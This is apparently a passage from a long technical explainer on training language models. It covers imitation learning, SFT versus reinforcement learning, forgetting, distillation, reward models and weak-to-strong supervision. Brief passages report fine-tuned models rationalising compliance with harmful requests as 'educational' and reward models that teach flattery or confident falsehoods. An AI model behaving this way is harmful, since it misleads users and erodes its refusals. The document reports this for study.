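Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

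1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

The learner then gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Pomerleau's shifted road images had the same purpose, but he had to guess how the van might drift. In the first rounds, the expert can take some steps itself, because a poor learner would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

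With enough rounds and data, DAgger produces a learner for which

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the lane can return to the middle within seconds, so u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. If the first mistake sends the van off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

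Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it did better than earlier methods on both games. Applying it directly to language models would be expensive, since annotators would have to continue a new batch of the model's unfinished answers in every round. The mathematician at Outlier who replaces a model's first wrong line does something similar on a small scale. Zhipu uses a cheaper approximation, which excludes the mistakes in coding recordings from the loss, although the new model may make different mistakes from the recorded ones.

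### When length does no harm

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. The older analysis counted the steps at which the learner and the expert differ, while this paper analyzed the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, over whole sequences.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most proportional to these amounts:

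| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward between 0 and R | R × C / n | H × R × C / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | H × C / n | H² × C / n |

H is the number of steps, n is the number of demonstrations, and C measures how many different behaviors the learner has to choose among. Language models use the same parameters for every token. If a user judges the whole answer right or wrong, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the answer's length.

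Suppose, hypothetically, that C is 20 and there are 10,000 demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the new upper bound on the failure rate is 0.2% at any length, while the older analysis gives a bound of 100% at 500 steps. C is far larger for a real language model, so the formulas are useful for seeing how errors grow with length, but not for predicting error rates.

The main result also assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. The quadratic penalty can return if the expert's choices are partly random and each step earns its own reward, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. This exception could matter for annotators, who would rarely write the same answer twice. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's shortfall. Results with small language models were similar but less clear.

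Current models complete tasks that take skilled people hours. This would be practically impossible if errors were independent and unrecoverable, as LeCun assumes, and occurred in anything like 1% of tokens. Under his assumptions, a model that gets a 5,000-token solution right 78% of the time could average only one error per 20,000 tokens. The models' success is evidence against those assumptions, but it doesn't test pure imitation, because developers also trained the models with reinforcement learning, which let them practice continuing their own text.

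In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math solutions of up to 16,384 tokens each. A larger model had written the solutions, and a program had removed those with wrong answers. With no reinforcement learning of its own, the fine-tuned model scored 95.1% on MATH500, up from 77.8%, and 66.0% on AIME 2024, up from 14.7%. The solutions included checking and backtracking, which an annotator's polished answer usually leaves out, so the model could learn by imitation how to repair a mistake.

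### New rules for a card game

A model can imitate its demonstrations well and still fail when the task changes slightly. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to compare how models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning perform after such changes.

In the first task, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that combines their values to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule. In the second task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It gave its moves as compass directions during training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The researchers also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it in New York and tested it in other cities.

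They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT first. From that common starting point, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation:

| Task | Change in the test | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | New card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | New card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
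| Streets, as text | Left and right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, as images | Left and right | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, as images | Other color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets, as images | Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The results for "left and right" are shares of correct steps, and those for cards are shares of solved games.)

In every row, more SFT left the model worse than it had been at the start. The model could probably still tell directions when its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, but it may have kept answering "north" when the new rule called for "left". In the card game, the researchers found that a heavily fine-tuned model similarly kept using the training rule.

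Both copies used the same amount of computation, but they got different kinds of practice. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each attempt, and the model could use the feedback to try again. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score with the new card values by 5.99 percentage points when it had ten attempts per game, but by 0.48 points when it had only one. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage in this game therefore seems to depend on the chance to revise.

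The experiments also showed why SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a result. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had gone through too much SFT on one rule. A developer who plans to use both should probably stop SFT once the model answers in the right format.

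### Longer training on better answers

Ren and colleagues argue that many studies stopped SFT too early, or used poor answers or weak models. They first reproduced the usual result. After one pass over 20,480 math solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at math, but it had gained little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. They then continued for eight passes. Scores outside math fell at first, then recovered and mostly ended above those of the base model. At the low point, the model wrote extremely long answers and kept exploring unproductive ideas. Its answers became shorter as its scores recovered.

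Repetition was more useful than variety in this experiment. With the same number and size of updates, eight passes over 2,500 solutions produced a score of 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 produced 48.0%. Training on InstructGPT's demonstrations also worked best with many passes. Clear signs of overtraining appeared only when the researchers combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

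They also compared different answers, keeping the base model and training settings the same:

| Training answers | Math (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human-written math solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Model-written math solutions, final version only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
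| The same solutions with the reasoning before them | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Model-written reasoning about a number game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including math. The solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and were typically short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps, so the result doesn't show that careful answers from paid annotators would do the same. It is still a useful warning, because the model may need to practice steps that a human reader can easily fill in.

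Training on Countdown, the game in the last row, improved scores in math, programming and science, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT only memorizes. In Countdown, the player combines several numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game that Chu and colleagues used. The demonstrations showed the model how to try an idea, check it and start again, which is useful for many kinds of problem. However, instruction following got slightly worse, and a weaker base model gained much less in math from the same data.

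The results also depended on model size. When the researchers trained four Qwen3 models on the full math reasoning, the one with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, while the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse. The smallest model seems to have learned mostly to write at length.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-parameter model, using the same problems, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates for both. SFT did better on all five math, programming, science and knowledge tests, but results on other tests were mixed. The researchers don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they didn't match total computation and their reinforcement learning setup may not have been optimal. SFT also had the advantage of copying solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model.

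### Matching the number of attempts

In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning lets the model attempt each problem several times, while the SFT dataset contains one answer per problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with eight attempts each. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average math score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8.

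They then fine-tuned the same base model on increasingly large sets of answers to the same problems:

| What the SFT data matched | Number of answers | Reasoning outside math, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Worse |
| Number of correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| Number of all attempts, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
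| The same, with a 90:10 mix of two sources | About 138,000 | Better |

Surprisingly, adding 98,000 answers with wrong results helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers still contain correct intermediate steps. Larger datasets also included more rare ways to solve a problem. The researchers used a model to label the methods, and it found 138. The rare methods solved more of the test questions as the dataset grew.

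Results also depended on which model wrote the answers. With one answer per problem, training on answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning gave better results outside math than training on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The 90:10 mix in the table took 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The developer therefore still had to do reinforcement learning first to get the best answers for SFT.

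Some of the scores outside math may reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning behind them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2% and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A version trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it probably failed to give its answers in the form the test program expected.

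*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that also read images and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning.

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they hold different things equal:

| Comparison | Kept equal | Still different | Better on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting model, computation | Reinforcement learning included feedback on each attempt | Reinforcement learning |
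| Ren and colleagues | Base model, problems, updates, batch size, answer length | Computation; SFT copied a larger model's solutions | SFT for reasoning, mixed otherwise |
| Hou and colleagues | Base model, problems, number of attempts | The best SFT answers came mainly from a model trained with reinforcement learning | About equal, or SFT with the best mix |

SFT can teach skills that carry over to other subjects, at least when the answers contain long, checked reasoning and the base model is strong. It is risky when the answers are short and all follow one version of a task. Annotators who write demonstrations for a card game should vary the rules as well as the wording of their prompts. None of these comparisons included thousands of careful, detailed answers written by paid experts, so we don't know how well those would work.

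### Losing old abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They tested the language model's older abilities on six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

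A method can avoid forgetting by barely changing the model, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method could achieve. As the models improved at the new task, their older abilities stayed almost the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was largest in math, where even a small improvement from SFT came with a sharp loss in older abilities.

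Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers to the new task's prompts had moved from its original answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ_y p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The sum is over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero if the probabilities of the answers haven't changed, and it becomes large when the new model almost never gives an answer that the old one often gave.

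Suppose a chat model opens emails with "Hello" half the time, with "Hi" 10% of the time and with "Great question!" the rest of the time. The developer wants to get rid of "Great question!", and the annotators happen to prefer "Hi". All the figures are invented:

| Opening | Original model | After rewarding any good opening | After copying the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
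| "Hi" | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
| "Great question!" | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.18 | 3.20 |

Both methods solve the problem equally well, but copying the annotators changes the model much more. It reverses a harmless habit without benefiting the user. A person's answer contains many such choices, and SFT trains the model to adopt all of them.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had already learned to recognize pictures of clothing. They had it decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so there were many equally good ways to respond. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about the clothing, while the size of the changes to its parameters explained no more than 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

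The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the network the least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same tradeoff as reinforcement learning itself. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training method.

These results come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows exactly why a larger divergence on one task damages another. A later study found a similar pattern, though. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on identical data, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.0% to about 70% on MATH500 with either method. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but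 only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its score fell 7.5 points after SFT and rose 3.8 points after reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues also compared the models' internal features and found that SFT quickly added many specialized ones, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training and preserved most of the existing features. This fits the idea that SFT changes a model more than necessary.

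Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. When Ren and colleagues trained base models on math solutions that included long reasoning, the models complied with more harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning did much less damage. In two thirds of the responses to harmful prompts from a model trained on the full reasoning, the model's own reasoning justified helping, for example on the grounds that the request was "for educational purposes". The habit of looking for a way around obstacles had apparently carried over from math, a kind of generalization that developers don't want.

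### Training on the model's own text

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting. It uses on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model being trained, and it makes bad answers less likely as well as making good ones more likely. Another research team had credited the bad answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both explanations on the chemistry questions by comparing four methods:

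| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Text from another source | More forgetting | More forgetting |

The method in the top left cell is repeated rejection sampling with the SFT loss, so the loss isn't the cause of the forgetting.

On-policy data helps because it mostly contains answers that already had fairly high probability under the model. If a developer keeps only the correct ones, their relative probabilities stay the same, as with "Hello" and "Hi" in the middle column above. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities diverge less from the old ones than any others that make every answer correct. As with all rejection sampling, though, the model can't learn from answers it never produces.

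A developer can still use human-written answers while limiting the damage. Annotators can edit the model's drafts instead of writing from scratch, which should keep more of the model's own wording. Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting of old facts by penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that mix SFT with reinforcement learning. In one, the model continues a reference answer from a supplied beginning. SFT trains it on that beginning, and reinforcement learning trains it on the continuation. Another uses SFT while the model does badly on its own attempts and switches to reinforcement learning when it does well.

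### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which Xiaomi and DeepSeek used for models described earlier, combines a teacher's knowledge with practice on the student's own text. The student writes the answers, and the teacher grades every token:

1. The student model samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The program runs the teacher on the same prompt and answer. At each position, the teacher computes how probable it finds the token that the student chose.
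3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. A positive result means that the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does.
4. An update makes tokens with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process starts again.

Suppose the student explains the moon landing by writing "People flew to Mars". With invented probabilities, the feedback looks like this:

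| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| flew | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| to | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mars | 0.2 | 0.001 | −5.30 |

The feedback shows exactly where the answer went wrong, whereas a program that only checked the final result would give the whole sentence a zero. SFT on the teacher's answers would make "Mars" less likely after "People flew to" only if the teacher happened to write "People flew to" in one of them.

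The teacher can also grade the text that comes after a mistake. If the student follows "Mars" with a correction, the teacher will probably assign it a higher probability than a paragraph about red dust, so the feedback will favor the correction. Like DAgger, this trains the student in situations it created. DAgger guarantees that errors grow in proportion to length, not to its square. In his lecture on synthetic data, Lambert notes that this guarantee is only an analogy here, because the theory counts wrong actions and distillation compares probabilities.

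On average, these updates reduce the following loss:

L(θ) = E Σ_t KL(student ‖ teacher)

The average is over answers that the student writes, and the sum runs over their tokens. SFT on a teacher's answers in effect reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(teacher ‖ student). That direction heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student has to cover all the teacher's ways of answering. On-policy distillation mainly penalizes the student for writing things that the teacher finds unlikely, so a student that always opens with "Hello" does fairly well even if the teacher sometimes writes "Hi". This makes the task easier for a small model, but its answers may become less varied.

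| | SFT on fixed answers | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the training text | A person or another model | The model being trained | The model being trained |
| Feedback | The next token to copy | A score for every token | Usually one score per answer |
| What the developer needs | Written answers | A teacher whose probabilities are available | Problems with checkable answers |
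| Practice with its own mistakes | No | Yes | Yes |

The method requires the student to write new answers throughout training, whereas a developer can collect fixed answers once and reuse them. The student and teacher normally have to split text into the same tokens, so Lambert thinks the method works best within one company's family of models. A human annotator can't replace the teacher, because people can't give a probability for every word in the student's answer.

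A company whose model is already the strongest has no better model to use as a teacher, but it can use a copy of its own model that has been given extra information. Lambert calls this on-policy self-distillation. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, a judge looked through the model's attempts for common bugs. When it found one, it inserted a hint into the text. Training then moved the model toward what it would have written with the hint, so that it could avoid the bug without the hint. An annotator's ideal answer could in principle serve as such a hint, and the model would learn from it without having to copy the exact words.

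## Rating answers instead of writing them

A demonstration can only be as good as what its writer can produce, even with better guidelines and stricter reviewers. But people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have written, and developers can use those judgments to train a model that writes better than its annotators.

### Four answers to a word puzzle

Suppose a user asks for a phrase that describes a dormitory and uses exactly the letters of the word "dormitory". An annotator could easily spend an hour on this and then submit something that almost fits. Ranking four attempts by a model takes about a minute:

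| Rank | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty room | It has the right letters and describes many dormitories |
| 2 | Dirty moor | It has the right letters but describes something else |
| 3 | Tidy room | It is one letter short |
| 4 | Noisy bedroom | It has four letters that aren't in the word |

Even if the annotator thinks of "dirty room", the demonstration contains less information than the ranking. SFT makes those two words more likely after this prompt, but doesn't show whether the letters or the meaning mattered more, or how good "dirty moor" would have been. In the ranking, "dirty moor" comes above "tidy room", which is some evidence that the letters matter more. One ranking is weak evidence, but thousands can separate the features that people care about from those that happened to be in a good answer.

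### Turning rankings into scores

To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and replaced the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest language model, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

The program splits each ranking into pairs. For a pair in which the rater preferred one answer, the loss is

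L = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer (the winner) and r_l is the score of the other (the loser). The function σ turns the difference into a predicted probability that the rater prefers the winner. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 2 and the other a 1:

| | Score difference | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
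|---|---|---|---|
| The rater preferred the answer with a 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| The rater preferred the answer with a 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

As in SFT, the push is one minus the predicted probability. In the second row, a step of size 1 would raise the winner's score from 1 to 1.73 and lower the loser's from 2 to 1.27, which would put them in the right order. In a real reward model, training can change the scores only indirectly, through the parameters.

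Ranking 4 answers to a prompt produces 6 pairs, and ranking 9 produces 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model began to overfit within a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update.

Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The team shifted the scores so that the average score of the annotators' demonstrations was zero. A positive score therefore means the reward model rates an answer above the average human-written one, and the next stage of training can search for such answers.

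### Training a model on the scores

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to maximize

r(x, y) − β log(p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x))

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty that grows as the model becomes more likely than the original SFT model to write the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has a score of 2.0, but the model is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3 and the result is about 1.7. An answer with a score of 1.8 that both models are equally likely to write has no penalty, so its result is slightly higher, at 1.8.

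The reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT models, so its scores are less reliable for text very unlike those answers. The penalty reduces the risk of over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

Reinforcement learning also made InstructGPT worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on pretraining text, and annotators liked the answers about as much as before.

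Not every developer uses the penalty. *Olmo 3* describes reinforcement learning without it, and reports that leaving it out caused no over-optimization or instability. But about four fifths of the prompts in that stage were for math, code or precise instructions, where a program could check the answers. Such checks are probably harder to fool than a reward model trained on people's preferences.

SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. A base model might respond to the puzzle about the dormitory with more puzzles, which would give raters nothing useful to rank. A strong base model may not need SFT first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve problems with checkable answers through reinforcement learning alone.

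### What the added training achieved

The added training clearly improved InstructGPT. The final model's win rate of 73.4% against the SFT model corresponds to a score difference of about 1 in the formula above. But the final model also required more human work, because people had to rank answers, so the result doesn't show how much the team would have gained by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

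Olmo 3 is a more recent example, with separate results for each stage. After SFT, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same pairwise loss without a reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since the start of this stage. For each prompt, the team took one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and treated the larger model's answer as the better one instead of asking human raters.

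These are the results for the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
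| Chat, with a model as judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The later stages helped most with following precise instructions, safety and difficult math. On MATH, an easier test, SFT had already brought the model to 95.6%, and the rest of the training added less than a point. The chat score rose with DPO but then fell back to its level after SFT, and recall of facts ended slightly lower than it had been after SFT.

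The team also tried different combinations of stages on the 7-billion-parameter version. The average score on ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Another experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model shows more directly what the bad answers contributed. When the researchers continued SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers from the DPO data, the average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on every test. When they instead trained the same starting model to prefer those answers to the ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned from better answers during SFT, so copying these made it worse. The contrast with worse answers still helped on average, although the score for following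 instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team used 20 machines to write the attempts and 8 to update the parameters, and those 8 spent three quarters of their time waiting for new attempts. SFT avoids this extra computation because the answers already exist.

### Why Meta preferred to buy preferences

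Thomas Scialom spent his whole alignment data budget on preferences because he thought training on them scales better. In a podcast interview that Interconnects quoted in 2024, he said it costs less, is easier and generally gives better performance.

Rating answers could cost less than writing them. As a rough calculation, suppose a rater earns $50 an hour and takes ten minutes to rank four answers. The ranking costs $8.33 and provides six comparisons, at about $1.39 each. An ideal answer that takes an hour to write costs $50 at the same rate. The comparisons overlap a good deal, so they are worth less than six independent ones, but the difference in price is still large.

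The total cost can still be high. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated from the figures for Llama 2 and from rumors that Meta had probably spent at least $10–20 million on preference data for Llama 3.1. Preferences may also become less useful when a developer changes models, because they usually concern the strengths and weaknesses of one model's answers. Good demonstrations are easier to reuse. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse preference data for another model, on a small paid contract, and failed.

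Olmo 3 used two models to create preferences, which also weakens the case for buying them from people, at least for math and code. Human judgment is harder to replace on questions of taste, where users may not prefer a larger model's answer.

### Why a separate reward model can help

Rankings contain information that demonstrations lack, which helps explain why they can improve a model. The reason to train a reward model on them first is less clear, because DPO can train the language model directly on the same comparisons. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from those comparisons, and sampling more answers doesn't add any human opinions.

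*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same result under idealized conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scoring rules. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible parameters.

They prove a similar result about demonstrations. A developer can turn a demonstration into a comparison by treating the annotator's answer as the winner and the model's own attempt as the loser, but in one version of this method, the updates are on average identical to those of SFT. Lowering the probability of all the model's attempts, regardless of quality, has no effect on average because the probabilities must still sum to one. To learn more than SFT can teach, the model needs information about which attempts are bad.

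In practice, the two-stage method did better. The researchers trained models to write summaries with each method, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimizer. For the two-stage method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was about 10–12 percentage points higher than direct training's across different amounts of data.

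Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, and the advantage remained when all the comparison data came from a single model. The explanation that held up best was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, and once the reward model has learned it, reinforcement learning only has to search among language models that do well by that rule, instead of every model that might fit the comparisons.

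Checking whether an anagram of "dormitory" uses the right letters takes one pass over them, and the same check works for any word. Finding an anagram requires a search. A reward model could therefore learn to judge anagrams from far fewer examples than a language model would need to learn to find them.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers first tested two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and the two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. They then made judging harder by scoring each summary on how many words it shared, in the same order, with one person's reference summary, and the two-stage method gained nothing. This score resembles the SFT objective, which also rewards matching one person's words. The benefit of a reward model seems to depend on raters wanting something simpler than a particular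 text.

These experiments don't directly compare rating with writing, because both methods used comparisons as training data. Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to SFT, and cite other work that found benefits there. But their own evidence comes from one task and fairly small models. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, since enough examples would show the model what to write in every situation.

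### Where raters go wrong

A reward model learns what raters prefer, which isn't always what is good for the user. For example, a user may want to tell a landlord that keeping part of a deposit is illegal. One answer agrees with the user, and another explains that it depends on local law. If raters tend to choose the agreeable answer, the reward model will give higher scores to agreement, and reinforcement learning will train the language model to flatter. An annotator writing a demonstration could also agree too readily, but reinforcement learning actively searches for whatever raters reward.

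The same applies to errors that sound convincing. A rater who doesn't know the law may prefer a confident false claim to an accurate answer full of qualifications, just as GPT-4o favored the LIMA-trained model's math answers. Asking raters to check each claim would help, but if checking takes an hour, rating loses much of its price advantage.

Raters are also rarely the people who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators could misread what a user wanted, because they saw only the text of the request.

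Even honest and careful raters can have preferences that no single score can represent, a problem that Swamy and colleagues also mention. Suppose three raters rank three openings for the email:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Formal | Friendly | Blunt |
| Ben | Friendly | Blunt | Formal |
| Carla | Blunt | Formal | Friendly |

Two of the three prefer formal to friendly, two prefer friendly to blunt, and two prefer blunt to formal. Any set of scores will contradict at least one of these majorities. Collecting more rankings from the same people won't help, so the developer has to choose whose preferences to follow or give different users different answers.

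The most serious limit is that some tasks are too difficult for people to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user intended, so neither their own written answers nor their ratings would be reliable training data.

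### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model trained on such unreliable data could still do better than its supervisors. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and ran the experiment in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, including some incorrectly.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels.
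3. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the larger model had achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and that copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

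The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering common-sense questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. Using a chain of intermediate-sized models as teachers helped.

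This is possible because the student has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, so the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. The student can also learn to copy the mistakes in those labels, sometimes within a single pass over the data, though larger students copied fewer of them. The researchers reduced this copying further by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

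Teaching a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer was much harder. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Developers need this kind of model, called a reward model, to train on ratings, so training on ratings may not work well when raters are much less capable than the model being trained.

Human demonstrations therefore limit how well a model can perform, but a model can exceed a weak teacher if it already knows how to do the task and the teacher's mistakes are hard to imitate. Human mistakes could be easier to imitate, because models have read so much human writing. These students had also seen plenty of human-level work during pretraining, whereas a future model would have few examples of work beyond human ability. Most of the tasks had short answers, so the results provide little evidence about copying long explanations.

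Later work has clarified some of the conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training for too long on the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. In tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained only on the labels it predicted were correct did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Such a network presumably has to learn from some questions with known answers, and these may be hard to find for tasks that people can't judge.

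Reward models remain a harder test. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines whether reward models trained by weaker ones keep their advantage when the preferences change. Its title suggests that gains on familiar comparisons don't always carry over to new ones.

AI agents doing research achieved the highest reported score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with a small Qwen model as the teacher and a larger, 4-billion-parameter one as the student. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

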